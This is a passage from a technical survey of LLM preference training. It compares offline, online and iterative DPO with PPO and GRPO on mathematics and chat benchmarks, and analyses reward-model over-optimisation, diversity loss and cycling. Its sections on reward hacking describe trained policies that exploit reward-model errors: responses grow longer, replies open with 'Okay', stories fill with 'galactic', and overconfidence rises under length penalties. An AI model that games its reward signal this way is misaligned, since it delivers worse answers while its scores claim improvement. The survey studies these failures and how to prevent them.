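On Math500, offline DPO raised accuracy by 6.3 points, and fresher preference pairs raised it by a further 3.5 to 5.2 points. Online DPO and GRPO differed by only 0.6 points, half of the standard error reported for either score. Using a generator up to 99 updates old did not measurably reduce accuracy. The standard errors describe variation between sampled answers, and repeating the training runs could produce further differences.

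Fresh pairs made a much larger difference on instruction following. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the responses.

| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
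| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 10$) | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 5$) | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat GRPO on three of the four measures, but their ranking on Arena-Hard depended on the judge. Online DPO was 5.1 points ahead of GRPO with GPT-4-1106 as judge and 3.9 points behind with GPT-4o. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case, so the reversal probably reflects the judges' different preferences. Both judges scored online DPO far above offline DPO.

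These large gains may overstate how much the model improved overall. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval win rate to 62.8%, well above the 43.5% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family. Training on 1,000 prompts is unlikely to have made the small model better overall. Its responses grew longer during training, which suggests that it was partly exploiting the reward model's bias toward longer responses. The same run lowered its Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

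Training with online DPO on both kinds of prompt together avoided this loss. The model scored 57.3% on Math500, 65.6% on AlpacaEval and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge. Lanchantin and colleagues did not run GRPO in this mixed setting, so the two methods cannot be compared there.

The comparison between online DPO and GRPO meets most of the conditions for fairness, but it does not control for KL. GRPO used $\beta = 0.001$ throughout, while DPO used 0.1 for mathematics and 0.01 for instruction following. In mathematics, online and semi-online DPO updated the reference model along with the generator, which weakened the constraint keeping them near the starting model, while GRPO kept its reference fixed. A higher score could therefore come from moving further from the starting model.

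The reference model also makes the effect of freshness harder to isolate in mathematics, because offline DPO kept its reference fixed. The instruction-following runs are a cleaner test because every form of DPO used the same β, a fixed reference, and pairs of the model's own responses labeled by the same reward model. The forms differed mainly in the age of their pairs.

### Iterative DPO against PPO on mathematics

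Lanchantin and colleagues did not test PPO, so their results cannot show how online DPO compares with it. Two 2025 studies compare PPO with iterative DPO, whose preference pairs can be up to a round old. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several methods and a reward for correct final answers. One method, RAFT, samples responses, discards the incorrect ones and fine-tunes on the rest.

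| Method | Math500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.3% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 23.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0% | 31.2% | 39.3% | 48.8% |
| RAFT | 77.4% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 79.0% | 39.3% | 39.1% | 52.5% |
| GRPO | 81.3% | 45.5% | 42.2% | 56.3% |

PPO's average was 3.7 points higher than iterative DPO's. Most of this lead came from Minerva Math, where PPO was 8.1 points ahead. On OlympiadBench, the two were nearly equal. Both methods improved the starting model by more than 25 points, so the failure that Xu and colleagues saw on programming problems did not recur here.

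Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier experiment from the same starting model, also with a reward for correct answers. They sampled several responses per problem and paired the best with the worst. PPO averaged 51.8% over five benchmarks and iterative DPO averaged 47.0%, according to the model card of their public release, RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, of which PPO solved 13 and DPO solved eight. That difference of five problems accounts for more than two thirds of PPO's lead in the overall average. Over the other four benchmarks, PPO led by an average of 1.9 points.

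Iterative DPO also reached 51.8% in that release, but only when it started from a checkpoint that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which had raised the score from 30.2% to 44.4%. PPO started without this fine-tuning, so the equal scores do not mean that the methods performed equally well.

On the three benchmarks that both studies used, PPO scored 2.5 points higher than iterative DPO in the earlier experiment and 3.7 points higher in the later one. The later experiment is not a fully independent replication, because several researchers worked on both studies and Xiong and colleagues used the earlier project's code for iterative DPO. They ran PPO, GRPO and RAFT in a different framework.

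RAFT's average on the shared benchmarks rose 3.4 points after such a change of framework, from 48.9% in the earlier experiment to 52.3% in the later one, although differences in evaluation may explain some of the rise. Iterative DPO, which kept the old code, rose by only 0.3 points. Xiong and colleagues tuned every method, but PPO's lead of 3.7 points is small enough that implementation could account for most of it.

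### Why the verdicts differ

In studies that train DPO on both offline and fresher pairs, we can split the gap between offline DPO and reinforcement learning into two steps. The first gives DPO fresher pairs, and the second replaces DPO with PPO or GRPO.

| Test | Offline to fresher DPO | Fresher DPO to PPO or GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue reward (Xu and colleagues) | +0.067 | +0.040 (PPO) |
| CodeContests (Xu and colleagues) | +3.2 | +19.2 (PPO) |
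| Math500 (Lanchantin and colleagues) | +5.0 | −0.6 (GRPO) |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4o (Lanchantin and colleagues) | +23.4 | −3.7 (GRPO) |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o (Lanchantin and colleagues) | +12.2 | +3.9 (GRPO) |

On every test except CodeContests, most of the gain comes from the first step. In the dialogue test, that step accounts for 63% of PPO's lead over offline DPO, although it also replaced human preference labels with a reward model's. A study that compares PPO only with offline DPO will therefore tend to credit PPO's loss function with gains that DPO could also have made.

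DPO's pairs do not have to be perfectly fresh, and the same seems to hold for GRPO's samples. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system, ran GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base with generation lagging behind training and got about the same accuracy as with synchronised training, even at the larger of the two lags tested. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for old samples matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation. DPO probably suffers most from a dataset that never changes or that other models wrote, and much less from a delay of a few dozen updates.

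Task difficulty helps explain the exception. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the starting model already solved a third to a half of the problems on the two larger tests, so a few samples usually included both right and wrong answers. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the model rarely solved any of the hard programming problems, and DPO depended on programs from the dataset. Those results therefore can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of off-policy pairs. A test that could separate them would train online DPO on hard programming problems with as many samples as PPO, and skip any problem for which the model wrote no correct program.

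The effect of tuning is harder to assess. Xu and colleagues set out to improve PPO, and without their changes it would have scored below iterative DPO on introductory APPS problems (18.0% against 34.2%). Lanchantin and colleagues tried many more variations of DPO than of GRPO, including different synchronisation intervals, extra loss terms and reference updates. In both studies, the method that received the most attention did well, and that attention may be part of the reason.

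Comparing iterative DPO with GRPO instead of PPO can make its deficit look larger. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, GRPO scored 3.8 points higher than PPO, so the substitution would have doubled iterative DPO's apparent deficit. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO led PPO by 1.5 points.

The GRPO variant in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments is even further from PPO. Because it uses each batch for a single update, clipping never takes effect, and a response's advantage is simply its score minus the group average. With $K$ responses,

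$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the whole group and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the other responses. The right-hand side is the advantage used in REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an older and simpler policy-gradient method, multiplied by a constant. Apart from the KL term, the variant is therefore RLOO with a slightly smaller step.

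*Back to Basics* (2024) compared RLOO with PPO on one summarisation task and two dialogue set-ups. With four responses per prompt, RLOO's win rates were 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points higher than PPO's. If that ranking carried over to Lanchantin and colleagues' tasks, online DPO would have beaten PPO there. But the 32-point gap suggests that PPO was poorly tuned in at least one of the three comparisons, so this inference is weak.

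## Exploiting errors in the reward model

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it scores some responses higher than they deserve. A policy trained to raise the reward model's score will produce more of these responses along with the good ones. Over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking, begins when the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

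### Quality against distance from the reference

Measuring this with human judges would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and PPO then trained a policy against each small model. The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

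$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. (The paper writes β for $b$, but it is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) By this formula, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at its starting level when the KL is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality peaked later and higher.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in offline DPO, which has no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a summarisation dataset with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. With a weak KL penalty, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of one pass over the data, then declined as the KL grew. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates with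 half the error of a quadratic in KL. The smallest model over-optimised soonest, and IPO over-optimised less than DPO.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments with the IPO loss, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased in both online and offline training, so fresh sampling did not remove the decline.

More preference data moves the peak in true reward only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 8.0 to 12.6, which allows about 25% more gain. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model,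 but these used best-of-$N$ sampling and direct reweighting of responses, not PPO or DPO. The theory also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives information only about the responses in it. Real reward models generalise to other responses, which can help or hurt.

KL is an imperfect scale for comparing methods, because two policies at equal KL can have optimised the reward model to very different degrees. Gao and colleagues found, for example, that PPO used far more KL than best-of-$N$ sampling to reach the same reward-model score.

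### How each method reaches the errors

PPO starts to exploit an error in the reward model as soon as the policy samples a response that the reward model scores too high. The score enters the advantage directly, and the update makes the response more likely.

On-policy DPO receives only the reward model's ranking of each pair, but the policy can still find and reinforce the same errors as in PPO. A response that the reward model overrates wins its comparisons, so the update raises its probability, and it then appears in more of the fresh pairs.

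Offline DPO never uses a reward model to score new responses. Its implicit reward still assigns values to those responses, but the preference pairs barely constrain these values, as the earlier three-response counterexample showed. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two action sequences, and DPO, IPO and a third loss all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. In their language models, the implicit reward of the weaker models correlated more strongly with response length than that of the stronger ones.

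Correct labels on fresh responses can repair offline DPO's implicit reward, but in PPO and on-policy DPO the reward model supplies the scores or labels, so the reward model has to improve.

### Does discarding score sizes protect DPO?

Suppose a policy's responses to a prompt have an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model correctly gives one good response a 4 but mistakenly gives a faulty one a 50. The table compares the push each response receives at the start of training, when DPO pairs it with a random sample.

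| Response | Score | PPO advantage | Win rate in DPO pairs | Win rate minus one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | +2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Faulty | 50 | +48 | 100% | 0.50 |

PPO reinforces the faulty response 24 times as strongly as the good one, unless the implementation rescales or caps rewards. DPO discards the size of the score and reinforces both about equally, which limits the damage from one update. The damage still accumulates, because the faulty response wins every comparison. If each round adds 0.5 to its log-odds, its probability rises from 1% to over 50% within ten rounds.

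A small, consistent bias has the opposite result. Suppose two versions of an answer are equally good and equally likely, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, PPO's optimum gives the longer version 73% of their combined probability. DPO with hard labels keeps pushing that share towards 100%, as it does for any pair in which the same response always wins.

Differences in quality between responses mask a small length bias at first. If the quality component of the score has a standard deviation of 1, a length bonus of 0.1 makes the longer of two responses win 53% of the time. If training makes the responses more alike and the standard deviation drops to 0.1, the same bonus makes the longer one win 76% of the time. GRPO has a similar problem when it divides by the group's standard deviation, while in PPO with unscaled rewards the bonus stays at 0.1. Discarding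 score sizes therefore protects DPO against a rare, enormous error but can make a slight length bias worse.

### Over-optimisation in recent runs

Quality can fall even when the policy is trained only on rankings. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories with online DPO. A judge compared each pair of fresh stories in both orders and output only "A" or "B", so training used no information about the size of the difference. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, provided the gold ratings. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size that reasoned before answering, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the later version.

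Not every policy declined. Across eight matched settings, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points from their peak, while those trained by judges that answered immediately lost 60. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly changed the KL at which quality peaked. These results can both hold if larger policies reach the same KL in fewer steps.

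These ratings depend on the gold judge, which belongs to the same model family and was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. Its ratings of the unusual stories from late in training may also be wrong, so the true decline could be larger or smaller.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a variant of GRPO and a 35-billion-parameter model. The reward model's score kept rising over 200 steps, but the policy got worse on outside measures. Its score on a mental health counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and its score on a creative writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

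Training against a reward model does not always cause visible harm. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge changed little after Kim, Bai and colleagues ran iterative DPO against a reward model. None of these groups trained both PPO and online DPO against the same reward model until quality fell, so their results do not show which method over-optimises sooner.

### Longer answers and lost mathematics

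The clearest sign of exploitation in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments is that responses grew longer. To counter this, they chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward, which avoids the worst checkpoints but leaves the training signal unchanged.

In the earlier benchmark results, online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy in mathematics, but joint training did not. The table adds the runs that trained on one task after the other. Its chat scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as judge.

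| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 23.7% | 32.0% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8% |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6% |

Training on chat and mathematics together, with the reward model for chat prompts and an answer checker for mathematics, kept nearly all of the gain from mathematics training. When chat training came last instead, it erased the earlier gain in mathematics.

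Reward exploitation is only one possible reason for the loss of mathematical accuracy after chat training. The chat run made about 48 passes over 1,000 prompts and received no reward for solving mathematics problems. Updates that improve chat can weaken mathematical skill even when the reward model scores every chat response correctly. The policy may also have begun to answer mathematics problems in a conversational style, where longer explanations leave more room for errors or for a final answer that the checker cannot read.

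Repetition of the same 1,000 prompts probably does not explain the loss of accuracy, because accuracy ended even lower in the run that went from mathematics to chat, which had 100,000 chat prompts. The success of joint training does not show whether forgetting or exploitation was the cause, since practising mathematics throughout would counteract both. A more direct test would use the Athene model to score the policy's mathematics answers from before and after chat training. Exploitation would be the likelier cause if the scores rose as accuracy fell, and forgetting would be likelier if both fell.

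### KL penalties

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not make moving a given distance safer. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in PPO, the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the other training settings.

A penalty can also be too strong. In Raychev and colleagues' runs, lowering the penalty weight β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The runs lasted only about 260 steps, so the strong penalty mostly prevented useful learning. Longer training might favour a larger β.

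An ordinary KL penalty also cannot stop the policy from exploiting a very large reward error. If the reference policy gives the faulty response from the earlier example a probability of one in a million, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of 13.8 from the reference. At $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty is 6.9 units of reward, while the gain is 48. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that stronger conservatism during offline training can amplify reward hacking in later online training, when the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

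Early stopping needs a trustworthy measure of quality, and validation loss is not one for DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found that stopping at the minimum validation loss selected a suboptimal checkpoint.

### Refreshed reward models

Another defence is to collect new labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds of PPO with a 410-million-parameter policy and a larger gold model in place of human labellers. After the first round, the gold score became negative at KL values above about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those values.

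The best method pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from the supervised checkpoint each time. Using only the newest labels also prevented the collapse, so the benefit did not come only from having more data. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting mattered because a damaged policy was hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

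A more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training, and the version with 79.2% accuracy on a fixed test produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. A reward model can be accurate on old responses but inaccurate on those a policy finds by optimisation. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, retraining the reward model on behaviours known to exploit it did not prevent further exploitation.

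### Controlling length

Length is easy to measure and so easy to penalise, but the policy can then exploit another flaw. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments, adding a length correction to DPO changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop over-optimisation.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty can redirect optimization pressure to other behaviors. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted four or eight points of reward for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty, in runs with four random seeds per setting. Plausibly, the policy dropped hedges and explanations because that is an easy way to shorten a response.

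Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, adds penalties as new undesirable patterns appear. Every five steps, a language model examines 32 recent responses for such patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one penalty to the list. A second model checks every response against the list and subtracts 0.5 points for each match. With the penalties, the final counselling score was 3.80 rather than 3.37, and the final writing score was 60.5 rather than 54.8. The reward model's scores were lower, as one would expect if the policy had exploited it less. The method still depends on a model detecting the pattern, and "Okay" openings spread as before until a penalty explicitly covered them.

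### Pessimistic ensembles

Several reward models trained separately are unlikely to make the same isolated mistake. A pessimistic method lowers a response's reward when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general rule for this from the shared objective:

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average is over the possible scores of one response. When β is very large, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean score, and when β is very small, it approaches the lowest. In between, a first correction to the mean subtracts the variance divided by $2\beta$.

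Suppose three reward models give the faulty response scores of 50, 2 and 1, and all give the good response a 4. The faulty response has the higher mean, 17.7. With $\beta = 0.5$, the pessimistic reward $\tilde r$ is 1.5 for the faulty response and 4 for the good one. But if all three models add 0.1 for extra length, $\tilde r$ also rises by exactly 0.1, because pessimism removes only errors on which the models disagree, not biases they share.

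Evidence for ensembles in PPO is mixed. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using only the latest one. Taking the lowest score worked better with larger reward models, and by the fourth round it performed nearly as well as pooling all the data. For GRPO, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead considers whether small changes to one reward model's parameters could flip the sign of a response's advantage, which would reverse the direction of its update.

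Barla and colleagues' PEPO adds pessimism to offline DPO without a reward model. It splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. Apart from a correction for each prompt, it then assigns each response the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, and rescales the results to sum to one. If one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60%, and another gives them 35%, 60% and 5%, the minimums are 30%, 10% and 5%. After rescaling, A has a probability of 67%, although neither policy ranked it first.

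On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. PEPO's win rate levelled off instead when its ensemble was large enough, which took two or three policies for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. At its best epoch, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% with the Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral-7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the stronger of two other pessimistic methods.

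PEPO's guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy one hopes to match, not every possible policy. However, the proof assumes a finite set of prompts and responses, and the error bound grows with the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for text. Generation requires running every policy in the ensemble, and the method produces no single checkpoint for further training. The experiments used a fixed dataset, so they do not test whether PEPO would prevent over-optimisation with fresh pairs. If the labellers consistently favoured longer answers, every part of the data would contain that preference and the policies would agree on it.

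## Loss of diversity and cycling over repeated rounds

Preference training usually makes a model's answers more alike. This reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and keeping the best, though it may not matter to someone who reads only one. If a model solves every problem in a set 20% of the time, ten independent attempts at a problem include a correct one 89% of the time. Suppose training leaves the model always right on half of the problems and always wrong on the rest. Its accuracy on a single attempt rises to 50%, but the chance that ten attempts include a correct one falls to 50%.

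### Three kinds of diversity

Token entropy is the randomness of the policy's next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens of sampled responses. It takes almost no compute to calculate, but it is a poor measure of how much responses differ in meaning. A policy that writes 300 tokens at an average of 0.3 nats each has 90 nats of entropy per response. This equals the entropy of a uniform choice among about $10^{39}$ responses, but all of them could be rewordings of one idea.

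Measuring variety within a prompt requires sampling several answers to it and comparing their words, sentence structures or meanings. Variety across prompts compares the answers to different prompts, and a policy can have much of one and little of the other. A policy with a different fixed answer for each of 1,000 prompts has no variety within a prompt but a great deal across them. A policy that picks at random from the same ten stock answers for every prompt has more variety within each prompt and far less across them. Baldo and colleagues' model lost variety across prompts when almost every story it wrote came to contain the word "galactic".

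None of these measures accounts for quality, so a policy can score well on them by writing nonsense. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to entropy. For tasks where the reward has several components, such as the separate test cases for a program, it proposes measuring the average distance between the answers' reward vectors. Two programs that each pass a different half of four tests are 4 apart, while two that pass the same tests are 0 apart, even if they are worded differently.

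### How much narrowing the objective asks for

The optimal policy shifts probability from lower-scoring responses to higher-scoring ones. With a score gap of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the better of two initially equally likely responses rises from 50% to 88%, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.69 to 0.37 nats. Because the two responses start out equally likely, learning any preference between them must lower the entropy.

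The same training can also increase diversity. If the reference model gives the worse response 95% of the time, training raises the probability of the better one from 5% to 28% and the entropy from 0.20 to 0.59.

Under the optimal policy, two responses with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy, however small $\beta$ is. If a mathematics problem has several correct solutions and the reward depends only on the final answer, the optimal policy uses all of them in their original proportions. A policy that settles on one solution has therefore lost diversity for some reason other than the objective.

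### A moving reference

The objective limits narrowing only if the reference stays where it is. Earlier, refreshing the reference for $k$ exact rounds had the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. Partial refreshing lies between the two extremes. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the new reference's log-odds that comes from the current policy, with the rest from the starting checkpoint. If $L_k$ is the change in the log-odds between two responses after $k$ rounds, then

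$$L_{k+1} = \alpha L_k + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the score gap. For $\alpha$ below 1, $L_k$ approaches $\Delta r / \big(\beta(1-\alpha)\big)$, so partial refreshing eventually has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $1-\alpha$. The table shows the better response's probability in the example above.

| Exact rounds | Fixed reference ($\alpha = 0$) | Half refreshed ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Fully refreshed ($\alpha = 1$) |
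|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 97.1% | 99.75% |
| Limit | 88.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

This algebra applies to PPO as well as DPO because they share the same objective. If a PPO run replaces the reference in its KL penalty with the latest policy, the penalty no longer counts earlier movement, and the optimum moves further from the original reference each time. PPO's clip does not prevent this, because many small permitted updates can add up to a large change.

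The DPO figures assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. With hard labels, the policy would not stay at 88% even with a fixed reference. Real rounds also stop before reaching the exact optimum, so the effect compounds more slowly.

Kim and colleagues criticise an existing method, REBEL, on these grounds. REBEL trains the policy's implicit margins to match the reward model's score gaps, with the previous round's policy as the reference. Their remedy is to subtract part of the reward that the policy has already absorbed:

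$$\hat r_k(y) = r(y) - \beta_c \log\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

If $\beta_c = \beta$, this is equivalent to keeping the reference fixed. With a smaller $\beta_c$, the log-odds settle at $\Delta r/\beta_c$, so the correction has the same effect as partly refreshing the reference.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five on-policy rounds with each method. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

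| Round | REBEL | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 44.1% |

REBEL's win rate fell after the third round, which fits the prediction, but the drop was less than one point. The KL weights also make it a poor test of the algebra. They were $10^{-6}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ in the first three rounds and stayed at $10^{-2}$ after that. If each round were solved exactly, the reward's multiplier would be 1,000,000 after the first round, and the last two rounds would add only 100 each. The policy would have collapsed almost completely in round 1, so the algebra does not explain why the win rate fell in round 4. Kim and colleagues also did not report the diversity of the answers.

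### Cycles and collapse in one model

Refreshing the sampler and refreshing the reference are separate choices, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies them together. Its main theorems concern IPO, the squared-error relative of DPO, because IPO's optimum has a simple formula. The model has one prompt and a fixed list of responses, with a table $P$ of the probability that each response beats each other one. These probabilities need not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Three settings control each round:

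- $\lambda$ is the sampling share, the fraction of responses that come from the current policy. The others come from a fixed source.
- $\alpha$ is the reference tracking defined above.
- $u$ is the update strength, equal to $1/\beta$. (The paper calls it β, the inverse of the convention here.)

If $w_i$ is the average win rate of response $i$ against the sampled responses, an exact round of IPO gives

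$$\pi_{k+1}(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref},k}(i)\,e^{u w_i}.$$

The sampled responses matter because they are the opponents in this average. Suppose two good responses have scores of 1 and 0, and many poor ones have a score of −5. Both good responses beat the poor ones more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with poor responses hardly separate them. If poor responses make up 90% of the samples, the good responses' win rates differ by 0.027, and at $u = 10$ IPO gives the better one 57% of their combined probability if they start out equally likely. If poor responses make up only 10%, the difference is 0.21 and the better one gets 89%. An improved policy produces fewer poor responses, so sampling from it can make IPO favor the better of the good responses more strongly within a single round.

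The paper proves that repeated rounds converge to a single policy, from any starting point, if

$$\alpha + \frac{u\lambda}{2}\,\|P - \tfrac12\| < 1,$$

where the norm is the most that the table of preferences, after subtracting one half from each entry, can stretch a vector. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be very strict. For four responses the norm can be as large as 1.21, so a guarantee that covers every possible table, with full on-policy sampling and a fixed reference, needs $\beta$ above about 0.6.

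When preferences are consistent, repeated rounds can collapse the policy onto a single response. The theorem assumes a clear ranking in which each response does at least as well as the one below it against every opponent. If the reference fully tracks the policy ($\alpha = 1$), the probability of the best response then approaches 100%. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the other responses always keep some probability, but it can become tiny when $u/(1-\alpha)$ is large. A more varied starting reference does not prevent this, because its influence shrinks with every round.

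The paper also attributes collapse to on-policy sampling, but its argument for this is weaker. Under the update rule above, a reference that fully tracks the policy leads to collapse even at $\lambda = 0$, when no pair contains a fresh response, because the better responses gain on the others every round. With only two responses, $\lambda$ makes no difference, because if one beats the other 73% of the time, its average win rate is 0.23 higher whichever of them dominates the samples. In the paper's simulations on transitive preferences, final entropy rose slightly as $\lambda$ increased. The moving reference is the main cause of collapse in this model, and $\lambda$ mostly changes how fast collapse happens.

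### Rock, paper, scissors

On-policy sampling matters much more when preferences form a cycle. This can happen when raters weigh different qualities, so that one answer beats another on accuracy, loses to a third on clarity, and so on around. In the paper's example, each of three responses beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. The balanced policy, which gives each response one third, is a fixed point. It is unstable if

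$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2u^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

With an edge of $a = 0.3$, each response wins 80% of the comparisons it should win. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the condition becomes $0.25 + 0.03u^2 > 1$, so oscillation begins when the update strength $u$ exceeds 5, or equivalently when $\beta$ falls below 0.2. The general theorem guarantees convergence only for $u$ below 1.9, but between 1.9 and 5, a policy that starts near the balanced one still returns to it.

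The table follows exact rounds at $u = 6$, just above the threshold, from a policy that slightly favours rock.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 2 | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 24% | 36% | 40% |
| 4 | 30% | 26% | 44% |
| 5 | 43% | 22% | 34% |

Because rock is the most common response at the start, paper wins the most comparisons and becomes more likely. Once paper is common, scissors wins the most, and then rock again. After five rounds, rock is again the most common response, with a higher share than at the start, so the swings are growing. At $u = 4$, they would shrink by about 15% each round.

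DPO has no such simple formula, but an appendix to the paper derives the corresponding condition:

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16a^2u^2\lambda^2}{3} \ge 1.$$

With the same settings, DPO starts to oscillate at an update strength of 1.25, a quarter of IPO's threshold. In the usual convention, this means DPO oscillates at any $\beta$ of 0.8 or below, which includes nearly every value used in practice.

### Why on-policy DPO can still converge

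Kim and colleagues' coverage theorem shows that on-policy DPO converges when the reference stays fixed and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cycles. These assumptions remove both causes of trouble. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO's optimum is independent of the sampling distribution if and only if preferences follow that model. Under these assumptions, every round has the same optimum, and changing the sampler affects only how accurately a finite batch estimates it.

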